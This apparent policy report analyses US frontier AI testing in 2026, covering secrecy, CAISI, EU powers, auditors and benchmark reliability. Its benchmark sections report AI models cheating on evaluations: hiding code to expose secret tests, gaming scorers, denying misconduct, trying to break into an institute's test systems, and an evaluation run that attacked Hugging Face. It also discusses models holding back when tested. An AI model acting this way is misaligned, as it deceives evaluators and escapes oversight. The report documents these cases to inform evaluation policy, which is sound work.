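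The order rules out mandatory licensing, so the government has no power under section 3 to stop a release, even if it examines a covered model and concludes that it is dangerous. Officials have used other laws for that purpose. In June 2026 they applied export controls to two Anthropic models, which effectively took them off the market. The power to block a product can persuade a company to cooperate with testers, but it is a crude substitute for a right to test because officials must decide whether to threaten a ban before they know what the model can do.

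How the 30-day period was set is good evidence that officials chose speed deliberately. An earlier draft of the order gave the government 90 days, while technology companies wanted 14, according to Geo News' *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models* (2026). Trump refused to sign that draft hours before the planned ceremony in May, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House on AI, had lobbied against the draft. He called the 30-day period "a game changer" because companies could take part without delaying their releases.

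In CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*, Sacks also describes an understanding that the order would apply only to models with a meaningful step up in cyber capability, not to incremental versions of existing ones. That would save testers a lot of work, but someone would still have to test each new version to know whether its improvement was small, and that would usually be the developer.

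The Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing appropriations and does not make clear what resources the agencies will have for technical work such as building the benchmark. It also warns that the voluntary design could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are narrow or if the review is too short. A larger appropriation could help with a short review, since more testers can do more in 30 days, but it would not make developers take part.

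### What the White House finished in August

On August 3, 2026, two days after the deadline, a White House official announced that the voluntary framework was complete. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the administration claimed to have met the deadline but would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The day after the announcement, officials went through it with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips.

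Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), citing three people familiar with the discussions, reported that the administration had no plans to publish the framework and that only participating companies would see the details. It was unclear whether any foreign government would count as a trusted partner, which matters to Britain because its own institute tests many of the same models.

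Different parts of the arrangement are secret for different reasons:

| Part of the arrangement | Who decides | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber benchmark | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Classified under the order |
| Threshold for covered models | The same agencies | Classified, according to Axios |
| Designation of a model | NSA director | Shared with developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
| Rules for government access | The agencies, with developers | Unclassified but unpublished |
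| Trusted partners | Government and developer together | Selection rules unpublished |

The order expressly classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) draws the same distinction. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, could not establish whether the White House was withholding the framework for national security, to avoid comments from outside experts or for another reason.

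The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit group, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration that month. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to hand over key documents anyway.

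This affects state officials as well as journalists. An official who hears that a model has "gone through the federal process" can't tell whether that means 30 days of expert testing or a short meeting, or whether the developer was free to choose the version it submitted. The people who rely on the results have not seen the rules the government will use to examine developers, though the largest developers have read and commented on them.

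### The halt to CAISI's assessments

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies put the order into effect. The article, which Hindustan Times ran as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said CAISI was still testing models internally. White House officials had also told the center to take down its May announcement about Google, Microsoft and xAI.

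According to the same people, the halt was partly about who would control testing. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted security considerations to play a bigger role. Some officials resented this and thought the order had given a new group work that CAISI already did. A presidential memorandum on national security from the same week mentioned security officials but not CAISI in its section on AI threats.

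NIST still released CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with published weights, on July 17, 2026, five weeks after news of the halt. By November 8, the center had "stopped publishing its research," according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Congress had begun asking in August why the center no longer made its findings public. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about CAISI.

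Officials have most likely let CAISI publish at least some work on Chinese models but kept its assessments of American ones private. They may instead have relaxed the halt in July and then tightened it again. The center has continued to publish on methods. On November 24 it invited comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), draft guidance for measuring how much AI helps people carry out a task. Guidance like this can help other testers, but an official can't use it to check what a developer says about a particular model.

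The halt may have removed less public evidence about American models than it seems. The 2024 agreements did not promise publication, and the recent CAISI assessments that members of Congress cite in the center's defense are of Chinese models. Even in May 2026, an outsider could not have checked most American system cards against CAISI's findings. The halt mainly took away the center's freedom to decide when a finding was important enough to publish.

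Two former government officials told the Associated Press that in the autumn, White House officials also asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of their offices. Some critics fear that political appointees could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, leaving CAISI with a larger budget and less independence.

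### Secrecy and publication

The case for secrecy is strongest for the test tasks. If the NSA published its cyber tasks, they could soon end up in models' training data and make later scores unreliable. A developer that knew the exact threshold could also tune a model to score just below it. Some of the best tasks may use unrepaired software flaws. Publishing those tasks would show criminals which flaws to exploit, and publishing the scores with them would show which model exploits them best.

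Testers may also need to promise secrecy to get access to models. A company takes a risk when it gives officials an unreleased model with its safeguards removed. If a poor result might appear in the newspapers or reach a competitor, the company has good reason to submit less or nothing, and under the present rules the government could not compel it to submit more. This is a serious argument for the order's confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements. The Congressional Research Service adds that gathering sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target. That is a reason both to restrict who holds the details and to collect fewer of them.

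Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser on June 26, 2026, to argue that published findings help later researchers and the private groups that build benchmarks (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He cites CAISI's work on DeepSeek, which found security weaknesses and so let American businesses avoid an unsafe product. He also supports the NSA's involvement and praises its expertise. He asks the administration to let the NSA and CAISI work together and to allow publication "to the extent possible".

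Budd's example shows how secrecy can harm security. A hospital choosing an AI product needs to know if the product is easy to hijack, but its purchasing staff will not see a classified report. Attackers can often find such a weakness by experimenting with the product, especially when anyone can download its weights, so classifying the report would mainly keep the information from defenders.

Publication also exposes errors. A tester may give a model too few tokens, use a faulty tool or miss a run in which the model cheated. If the process is secret, only the testers and perhaps the developer can find these mistakes, and the developer has no reason to complain about a result that makes its model look safe. Publication lets outside researchers compare the method with their own and try to repeat it. They can also notice when officials quietly change a conclusion, which offers some protection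 against the political interference that CAISI's critics fear.

Taylor answers the worry about informing attackers with an example from cryptography. The algorithms that protect federal systems are public, and NIST chose its newest ones in an open process that let outsiders look for flaws. He argues that people trust the standards because of this openness. The comparison works well for test methods but less well for test tasks. A good cipher stays secure after publication because its users keep their keys secret. A benchmark's secret tasks are like those keys, and a test loses much of its value when its tasks are public.

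The two sides disagree less than it seems, at least about tests of models already on the market. A government can keep its tasks secret and still publish the score, the harness, the token budget, the number of runs and the uncertainty. CAISI and Scale AI did something like this with their chemistry test, releasing results without giving developers the questions. If vendors have yet to fix a flaw, the agency could publish after they do. Taylor similarly proposes that CAISI offer a public tier of evaluations alongside the classified process, starting with biodefense, child safety and methods for tracing synthetic media.

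The argument for secrecy is convincing for a limited period when an unreleased American model has a dangerous new capability, because even its score could help a rival or an attacker. That argument does not apply to the voluntary framework, which sets out procedures for confidentiality, access and choosing partners. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy research group, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The White House could address his objection by publishing the procedures while keeping the benchmark and threshold classified.

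### The European Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to require developers to give it access to their models. The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. Under Article 91, it can require a developer to hand over documents and information. Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model if these are not enough to judge whether the company complies, or if it wants to investigate a "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Commission can appoint independent experts for the evaluation and demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code.

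The Commission can also require a company to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that refuses access faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. CAISI cannot penalize a developer that refuses it access.

These powers also have limits. The Act does not require a company to get the Commission's approval before releasing a model, so European officials may be investigating a model that millions of people already use. American testers can see a model earlier if the developer agrees. The Commission also needs skilled staff to make use of its right of access. An official who has the source code but no engineers to run long agent tests could have to ask the company to explain its own results.

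UK AISI has several times CAISI's money but, like CAISI, needs companies' consent to test their unreleased models. It has tested many of them, which shows that a well-funded institute can do a lot without legal powers, at least while developers find its work useful. But it still has to ask companies to guarantee that they will not log its tasks, whereas a legislature could prohibit the logging. Lack of authority therefore can't be the whole explanation for weak testing, because UK AISI is less limited than CAISI, and neither can lack of money, because UK AISI still has to bargain over access.

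### Who selects and pays outside evaluators

Private evaluators could check claims that governments lack the staff or access to check. But an evaluator that relies on developers for income, or for permission to see the next model, has a reason to avoid embarrassing them. Companies also pay their financial auditors, but the law requires those audits, and regulators can punish auditors who do them badly. AI developers mostly decide for themselves whether to invite an evaluator.

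Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under government supervision. Frontier developers would fund the body and could volunteer models for testing up to 30 days before release. Taylor objects that this "places the measurement inside the institutions being measured". The plan would quickly solve the funding problem, since the developers are rich, but they could still withhold a model they didn't want tested.

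Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed a stricter form of outside checking in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). They define an audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. Their four "AI Assurance Levels" run from time-limited audits of a system to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Readers could use the level to judge how much to trust a result, since an auditor at the lowest level might find an honest mistake in a system card but could easily miss a deliberate misstatement.

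Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company over a longer period, could do more. Taylor compares their work to chip manufacturing, where engineers measure a wafer at each step to find out which one failed. Testing a frontier model just before release is more like inspecting the finished wafer. He also cites the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which an OpenAI system carried out during a cyber evaluation. Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion five days before OpenAI linked it to the test. An outsider with access to the test logs might have made the connection sooner, but only if they had watched the runs as they happened.

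In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match the commitment. Outsiders can judge these pledges better once they know who picks the evaluators, which logs and internal models the evaluators can see, and whether they can publish a finding over the company's objection. Evaluators who work alongside a developer's staff every day may come to share their assumptions. Congress guarded against a similar danger in weapons testing by making the Pentagon's test director independent of acquisition officials.

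That same month Trump asked leading developers to undertake "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. By November his administration had not said how it would monitor this, according to the Associated Press.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to disclose how far third-party evaluators took part in their assessments of catastrophic risk. A buyer can therefore learn that nobody outside the company checked a claim. But the rule does not require outside checks, and it sets no standard for how independent evaluators must be or how much access they must have.

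Because federal agencies are large customers, they could ask for more without waiting for a general audit law. Taylor suggests that they write contracts requiring a supplier to show what it tested, by what method and with what uncertainty. He cites NIST's program for validating cryptographic products, which has run since 1995 and helped create a market for trustworthy ones. A purchasing rule would apply only to companies that want government business, and only to the versions they sell to the government, but agencies could insist on access before signing.

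### What Congress could add

CAISI still has no permanent basis in law, so the executive branch, which has already renamed it, could also close it. The bill that the House science committee advanced in June 2026 would make the center harder to abolish and might help it recruit. But a law that only establishes a testing center leaves developers free to refuse its requests.

Other proposals would go further. The Congressional Research Service lists a 2025 bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, that would require evaluation of certain models before deployment. It also lists a discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, that covers transparency, assessment and security testing of frontier models. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for AI safety, wants the government to be able to block releases that pose an unacceptable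 risk to national security. Congress could instead require only that companies let the government test their models. Companies would not have to wait for approval, so lawmakers who worry about slowing innovation might accept this requirement more easily than licensing.

The 1983 weapons-testing law offers a model for the rest. The Pentagon's test director must give Congress an annual report with an unclassified version. If CAISI's director had the same duty, White House officials could still classify a dangerous result, but they could not lawfully stop all public reporting by the center.

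## Why benchmark scores do not settle capability claims

Even if CAISI could demand access to any model and publish anything it found, officials would still have to know what its test scores meant. Reviewers have found serious errors in some of the best-known public benchmarks, along with signs that models had been trained on the questions. Agents have also cheated on tests. Testers with enough time and money can fix many of these faults, but not all of them.

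### Faulty test items

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that AI companies cited widely when they launched models. In each problem, a model receives a description of a real fault in open-source software and the code from before the fault was fixed. The model writes a fix without seeing the tests used to grade it, and it gets credit only if the fixed code passes all of them. OpenAI selected the problems in 2024 from 1,699 in an older benchmark, after three engineers independently reviewed each one.

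That review missed many flawed problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team rechecked any flaw they reported. The auditors found serious flaws in 82 of the problems (59.4%). In most of these, the tests required a detail that the description never mentioned. One test required a function named "get_annotation", so it failed any repair that did the same job under another name. Other tests covered work that the description had not asked for. In one case, a programmer had originally fixed three faults together, and the tests covered all three although the description covered only one.

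OpenAI chose to audit problems that models often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed problems are about 16% of the full 500. If nobody could honestly pass the tests for those 82, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit, so models may have been running out of solvable problems. OpenAI did not audit the other 362 problems in this way, and some of their tests may be too lenient.

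FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, also contained many errors, although expert mathematicians wrote and vetted it. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, keeps nearly all of the problems private. In May 2026, it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released that June, addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). Epoch repaired 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338.

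Because the problems are private, few outsiders could have spotted the wrong answers. The NSA's classified cyber benchmark will have the same weakness and will probably need several rounds of checking. More funding can reduce these errors. Paying six experienced engineers per problem is expensive, but the work is well understood.

### Contamination

The same OpenAI audit found that models had memorized parts of the test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. One had hidden tests that required a parameter named "edit_only", which the problem description did not explicitly call for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced the parameter and concluded that the hidden tests would check for it.

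To find out how far the problem extended, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models about each task: GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 was given the official repair and had 15 turns to get the other model to reproduce it. Another model graded the answers, and for the worst cases OpenAI also checked that GPT-5's questions had not revealed too much. All three models could reproduce parts of some tasks or repairs. Gemini could recite details of a task's description and repair, including line numbers, from its identification code alone.

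This is strong evidence that each model had seen some of the test, but much weaker evidence of how many points any of them gained as a result. OpenAI reports that models are more likely to solve problems they have seen, but it does not estimate what each model would have scored on unseen ones. An official comparing two products would need that estimate, since one model may have memorized more than the other.

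OpenAI advised developers to switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of memorization. But within eight months the best pass rate on that benchmark's 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3%, and OpenAI has since audited it too.

An agent with internet access during a test may find a benchmark's answers online, even if the benchmark appeared after the model was trained. CAISI's *Background*, an introduction to the center's study of cheating, cites a Scale AI experiment in which models' performance fell by about 15% when testers blocked access to Hugging Face, where many benchmarks are stored. A government tester can prevent this by cutting the connection, but some realistic tasks need the internet.

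### Harness effects

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by making moves. The score depends partly on how many moves the player needs compared with people. In September 2026 the ARC Prize foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on it with two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a best score of 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other.

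The harnesses differ mainly in what information the model retains. With the standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it writes for itself. The "provider adapter" also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarizes long histories, using features OpenAI built for its models. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning the model does before it acts.

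| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two best scores come from different effort settings. At the same "high" setting, the gap between the standard harness and the provider adapter is 45 points. Effort made a large difference with the standard harness and almost none with the adapter. Even with its reasoning switched off, Astra scored higher with the adapter than it did at any setting with the standard harness. The higher of the two best scores cost about $19,000 to produce, and the lower cost about $26,000.

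OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games when it could keep its reasoning and summarize its history. OpenAI trains its models to work this way and uses the same settings in its own products, so it considers a test without them unrealistic. ARC Prize replies that a shared, minimal harness allows a fair comparison between companies, and it now publishes both results.

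A buyer should give more weight to OpenAI's argument if the product she receives will have the same settings, but ARC Prize's standard harness is more useful for comparing suppliers. Mixing results from the two setups causes confusion, as it did for many people at Astra's launch. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's own coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. With that harness for both, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain but 37 points smaller than the one readers saw.

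Outside testers cannot always find out how a developer's methods differed from their own. In 2025 Epoch's results for OpenAI's o3-mini on FrontierMath did not match the company's. In a passage quoted in *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, Epoch suggested a better harness, more computing or a different set of problems as possible reasons, but acknowledged, "We lack full insight into their methods." OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had exclusive access to part of it. Officials have even less information than Epoch had when they read a system card that does not describe the harness.

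The choice of harness could also have legal consequences. If the NSA set its threshold for a covered frontier model at 80% on a test that behaved like ARC-AGI-3, a model like Astra would be covered with one harness and not with the other. The agency would have to decide which harness to use before it could apply the threshold.

### Scoring of cheating

METR summarizes a model's ability as a "50% time horizon", the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026 METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected cheating more often than it had with any public model tested on the same harness. In one task the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the secret tests. In another it extracted source code that spelled out the expected answer.

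METR (2026) then had to decide how to score those runs. It published the result of each option.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR usually counts runs in which a model cheated as failures, but this may be too harsh, since the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding them left METR without data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

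METR does not consider any of the three measurements robust. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so an independent evaluator relied partly on the developer's own figures. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but it warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

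CAISI found less cheating when it searched its older test logs. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, distinguishes "solution contamination", where the agent finds information that gives the answer away, from "grader gaming", where it satisfies the automatic scorer without doing the task. Each type of successful cheating appeared in 0.1% to 0.3% of the logs on two public benchmarks, including SWE-benchVerified. The share was 4.8% on CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench, a test of exploiting known software flaws.

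One case from that test shows how a score can be wrong even when the scorer works as designed. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, was supposed to make a server hang by exploiting a particular flaw. Instead, it sent endless random data until the server stopped responding. The scorer recorded a success, although the model had shown no skill at exploiting the flaw. CAISI describes several such loopholes that more than one model found. The benchmark had only 15 tasks in this analysis, so a single loophole could noticeably affect a model's score.

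CAISI regards its percentages as lower bounds because its search software may have missed some cases. Its logs also came only from models released in 2025 or earlier. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, covers newer models and found that all of them attempted to cheat on its cyber tests. According to The Decoder, the rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. These rates cannot be compared directly with CAISI's because they count attempts, while CAISI's count successes, which it noticed were much less common.

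When UK AISI asked the models whether they had done anything prohibited, they did not reliably admit it, and they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. In the most serious case, a setup error had made a task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside server to try to get into the institute's own test systems. The attempt failed but set off a security alert.

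UK AISI therefore has people read transcripts before it publishes a capability result. To the best of its knowledge, no cheating has inflated the results it has reported. Reading more transcripts requires more staff, so this too depends partly on money. But the institute expects its detection methods to become less effective as models improve, and more readers would not help much if people cannot recognize a model's cheating.

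### Saturation

Epoch launched FrontierMath's hardest tier in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch declared the tier saturated. Epoch scores models on the corrected tier's 41 private problems, so 97.6% means Astra missed one.

The correction accounts for only part of the rise. A score of 5% on the original set means two or three problems solved. Even if the best model of 2025 had also solved all 12 problems that Epoch later repaired, it would have solved at most 15 of 43, or about 35%. Most of the improvement over those 14 months must have come from better models, better harnesses or more computing.

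Only one problem in the tier remains unsolved, so it can no longer show whether the next model is better at mathematics than Astra. Government testers may soon have the same difficulty with cyber tests. In its announcement of Astra, OpenAI claims a score of 100% on ExploitBench, which the British and American institutes used in July to compare Kimi K3 with other models. If the claim is right, the test can still measure how far behind a weaker model is, but it cannot distinguish Astra from a stronger successor. Someone then has to pay for a harder test, which may not stay useful for much longer than this one did.

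### Tests and the abilities they stand for

FrontierMath problems have answers that a computer can check. Officials mostly care about tasks without such answers, such as running a network or planning an operation. Few tests exist for military and infrastructure tasks of this kind. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argue that ordinary benchmarks can overstate or understate what a model can do in such settings. Three of the paper's 18 authors work at UK AISI.

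A benchmark can overstate ability because any task precise enough to score automatically is also precise enough to train on. Even if the test items stay secret, a developer can make a model very good at similar tasks without improving it equally elsewhere. Benchmarks also omit many of the complications of real work. Kapoor and colleagues cite research that found software maintainers would reject many of the AI-written fixes that pass SWE-bench's tests.

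But an agent can also fail a test for reasons that have little to do with its ability. It may get stuck on a website's check for human users or reach a limit on how many requests it can send. Testers with hundreds of tasks cannot step in each time, and they cannot spend much on any one task. Anthropic spent about $20,000 on an experiment in which its agents built a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. Few evaluators could afford to spend that much on each of hundreds of tasks.

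The paper proposes complementing benchmarks with a few long, real-world tasks. Testers would help the agent past obstacles irrelevant to the test, then study its logs closely. In the first trial, the researchers asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They were more interested in the publishing process, which includes security certificates, a privacy policy, compliance forms and Apple's review, than in the programming. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with a widely used open-source harness and had its own virtual computer and email account. The researchers did two practice runs before the actual trial.

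The agent built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in about 45 minutes. Apple approved it ten days later. People had to step in five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because the agent could not find login details it already had. The run cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and nearly all the rest was spent on checking whether Apple had replied.

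A benchmark would have recorded a pass, but the researchers learned from the logs that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking them for one. The published app also had a sound switch that did nothing and a badly formatted screenshot. Apple's review was an undemanding test, and because the reviewers raised no objections, the researchers could not see how the agent would deal with rejection.

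One success with one simple app cannot show how often an agent would succeed, and the team acknowledges that such trials are hard to repeat and cannot cleanly rank models. The trials are useful as early warnings. The team told Apple about its results four weeks before publishing them because others could use the same method to flood the App Store with automated submissions. A government could use similar trials to find out whether something is possible before it becomes common, but it would need experts in each field to judge the results.

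A single cyber test can both overstate and understate what a model can do. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), as a security blog summarizes it, covers UK AISI's trials of the model on simulated networks. The networks had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alerts, so its successes overstate what it could do against a well-guarded company. But its performance was still improving when the testers reached their limit of 100 million tokens, so an attacker with a larger budget could achieve more than the tests showed.

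### Why failures prove less than successes

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound. If a model tries to break into a test system and fails a hundred times, testers know only that it failed under those conditions, whereas one success by legitimate means would show that it can break in.

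OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo originally succeeded in 5% of cases on a test of exploiting a common kind of memory error in software. Other researchers then gave the same model a better harness, and it succeeded in 71% of cases on the first attempt and 100% with repeated attempts. A government relying on the first result would have concluded that the model was nearly harmless in this respect.

Testers can miss an ability by chance alone. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of succeeding at a dangerous task on each attempt. Testers who run it 100 times have a 37% chance of seeing no success. An attacker who runs it 1,000 times is almost certain to see at least one. A larger budget would help by paying for more test runs, but these figures assume that the attacker's harness is no better than the testers'.

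Models can often tell when they are being tested and may behave differently. This has little effect on claims that a model can do something, so Kapoor and colleagues told their agent that it was being evaluated, reasoning that a published app demonstrates the ability whether or not the agent knew about the test. Test awareness weakens claims that a model cannot do something much more, because a model that held back would fail in the same way as one that lacked the ability. Testers can try to train a model out of holding back, but Barnett and Thiergart point out that this requires examples of correct answers, which people do not have for skills beyond their own.

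Barnett and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, and they believe that no amount of behavioral testing can remove this limit. They concede, however, that testers can rule out misuse by people without finding everything a model could ever do, as long as they are better than the attackers at drawing out dangerous abilities. Testers with the helpful-only version and permission to fine-tune it have a real advantage over amateurs and a smaller one over a foreign intelligence service. Testers lose most of that advantage if somebody steals the model's weights or the developer publishes them.

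At most, a system card can properly claim that a team with certain skills, access and computing power tried to make the model do something and failed. An official can check that claim by asking who was on the team and how much they spent, but she has no way to check a flat statement that the model "cannot" help build a weapon. Better-funded testers and stronger access rights could make a failed attempt more convincing evidence that the model lacks a capability, but would not make it proof.

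A single success also shows that a model can do something, but not that it does it reliably. A security official should worry about a model that breaks into a hospital's network once in a hundred attempts, while a department would have no reason to buy a model that repaired the network that rarely.

### When a ranking is enough

Defenders of benchmarks can accept most of this and still find benchmarks useful. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high still shows which of two people is heavier and whether either is gaining weight. Kapoor and colleagues similarly write that evaluations have always had flaws and need only be a useful proxy for progress. They add that saturated tests can still measure how cheaply and reliably a model does the work.

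The FrontierMath correction supports the defenders. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reproduces Epoch's finding that the repairs raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar. That makes sense, because a wrong official answer penalizes every model about equally.

Other faults affect some models more than others. One developer's training data may contain more of the test than another's, and a harness may suit one company's models better. Cheating can also change the ranking. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that METR's time horizon of 11.3 hours puts GPT-5.6 Sol behind Claude Mythos, but that counting the cheating as success would make the horizon more than 20 times as long. CAISI adds that a loophole effectively penalizes models that follow the intended rules. A ranking is trustworthy only if the testers use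 comparable conditions and unseen tasks, check the logs, and choose a test that the leading models have not saturated.

Under those conditions, a ranking is enough for several government decisions. A small testing office can use it to choose which of a dozen new models to examine first, and a purchasing agency can use it to draw up a shortlist for trials with its own staff. A ranking can also show roughly how far foreign developers are behind, as when UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability. If the White House wants to review only models that are meaningfully more capable, comparing each new model with its predecessor would be a reasonable first filter.

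Some decisions depend on how capable a model is in absolute terms, which a ranking does not show. A model may rank last in a comparison and still be able to help an attacker, or rank first and still be too unreliable to run a power grid. An official who has to warn hospitals, approve a model for use in weapons planning or take one off the market needs tests designed for that setting to find out what the model can do there.

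## Missing tests for military and critical-infrastructure use

A model that can break into a water company's computers may still be unfit to run its pumps. Discussions of how "capable" a model is often treat these as one ability, but officials need different evidence for each. One genuine success is enough to show that a model could attack the company. Before officials let it run the pumps or advise a commander on where to send troops, they need good evidence that it almost never makes a serious mistake, including during a storm or an attack.

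### Tests of attack and tests of use

Governments have done more to test how models could be used in attacks. Examples include UK AISI's simulated networks, the NSA's classified cyber benchmark, and DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that CAISI and Scale AI released on October 28, 2026. DualChem's questions cover dual-use work such as designing and synthesizing molecules. The frontier models that Scale tested typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best score was about 67%. FedScoop reports that models often recognized a question as potentially dangerous and answered it anyway. They were no more willing to answer when the benefit was high and the risk low. These results are useful to officials assessing the risk of poisons, but a chemical company can't use them to judge whether a model would run a reactor safely.

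Scale sells such tests, so it gains if officials decide they need more benchmarks like this one. Its policy chief told FedScoop that the company "could easily go build this over and over again across any domains". But the first benchmark from Scale and CAISI appeared 20 months after they announced their partnership in February 2025. The government chose chemistry as the first subject, and Scale would not discuss what might come next.

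AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), the held-out testing program that NIST launched on July 27, 2026, focuses less on danger. NIST (2026) describes it as an isolated testbed to which developers can volunteer their models. NIST's *FAQs* list quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics data and events in videos as the first three subjects, with more to follow. All three involve analyzing images. None is a mission benchmark, though spotting events in video has some relation to surveillance work.

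The testbed could be more useful if other organizations supplied data. *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the testbed is open to data providers as well as developers. An electricity company could in principle contribute images of damaged equipment that have never been online, and NIST could test models on them without giving developers the images. But developers who expect a poor result can choose not to take part.

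Mystic Depot is a more direct attempt to build mission benchmarks. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, launched it in March 2026 with the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The two agencies asked industry for a common harness for testing any vendor's AI, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026). They wanted to check new models against mission benchmarks as soon as developers released them.

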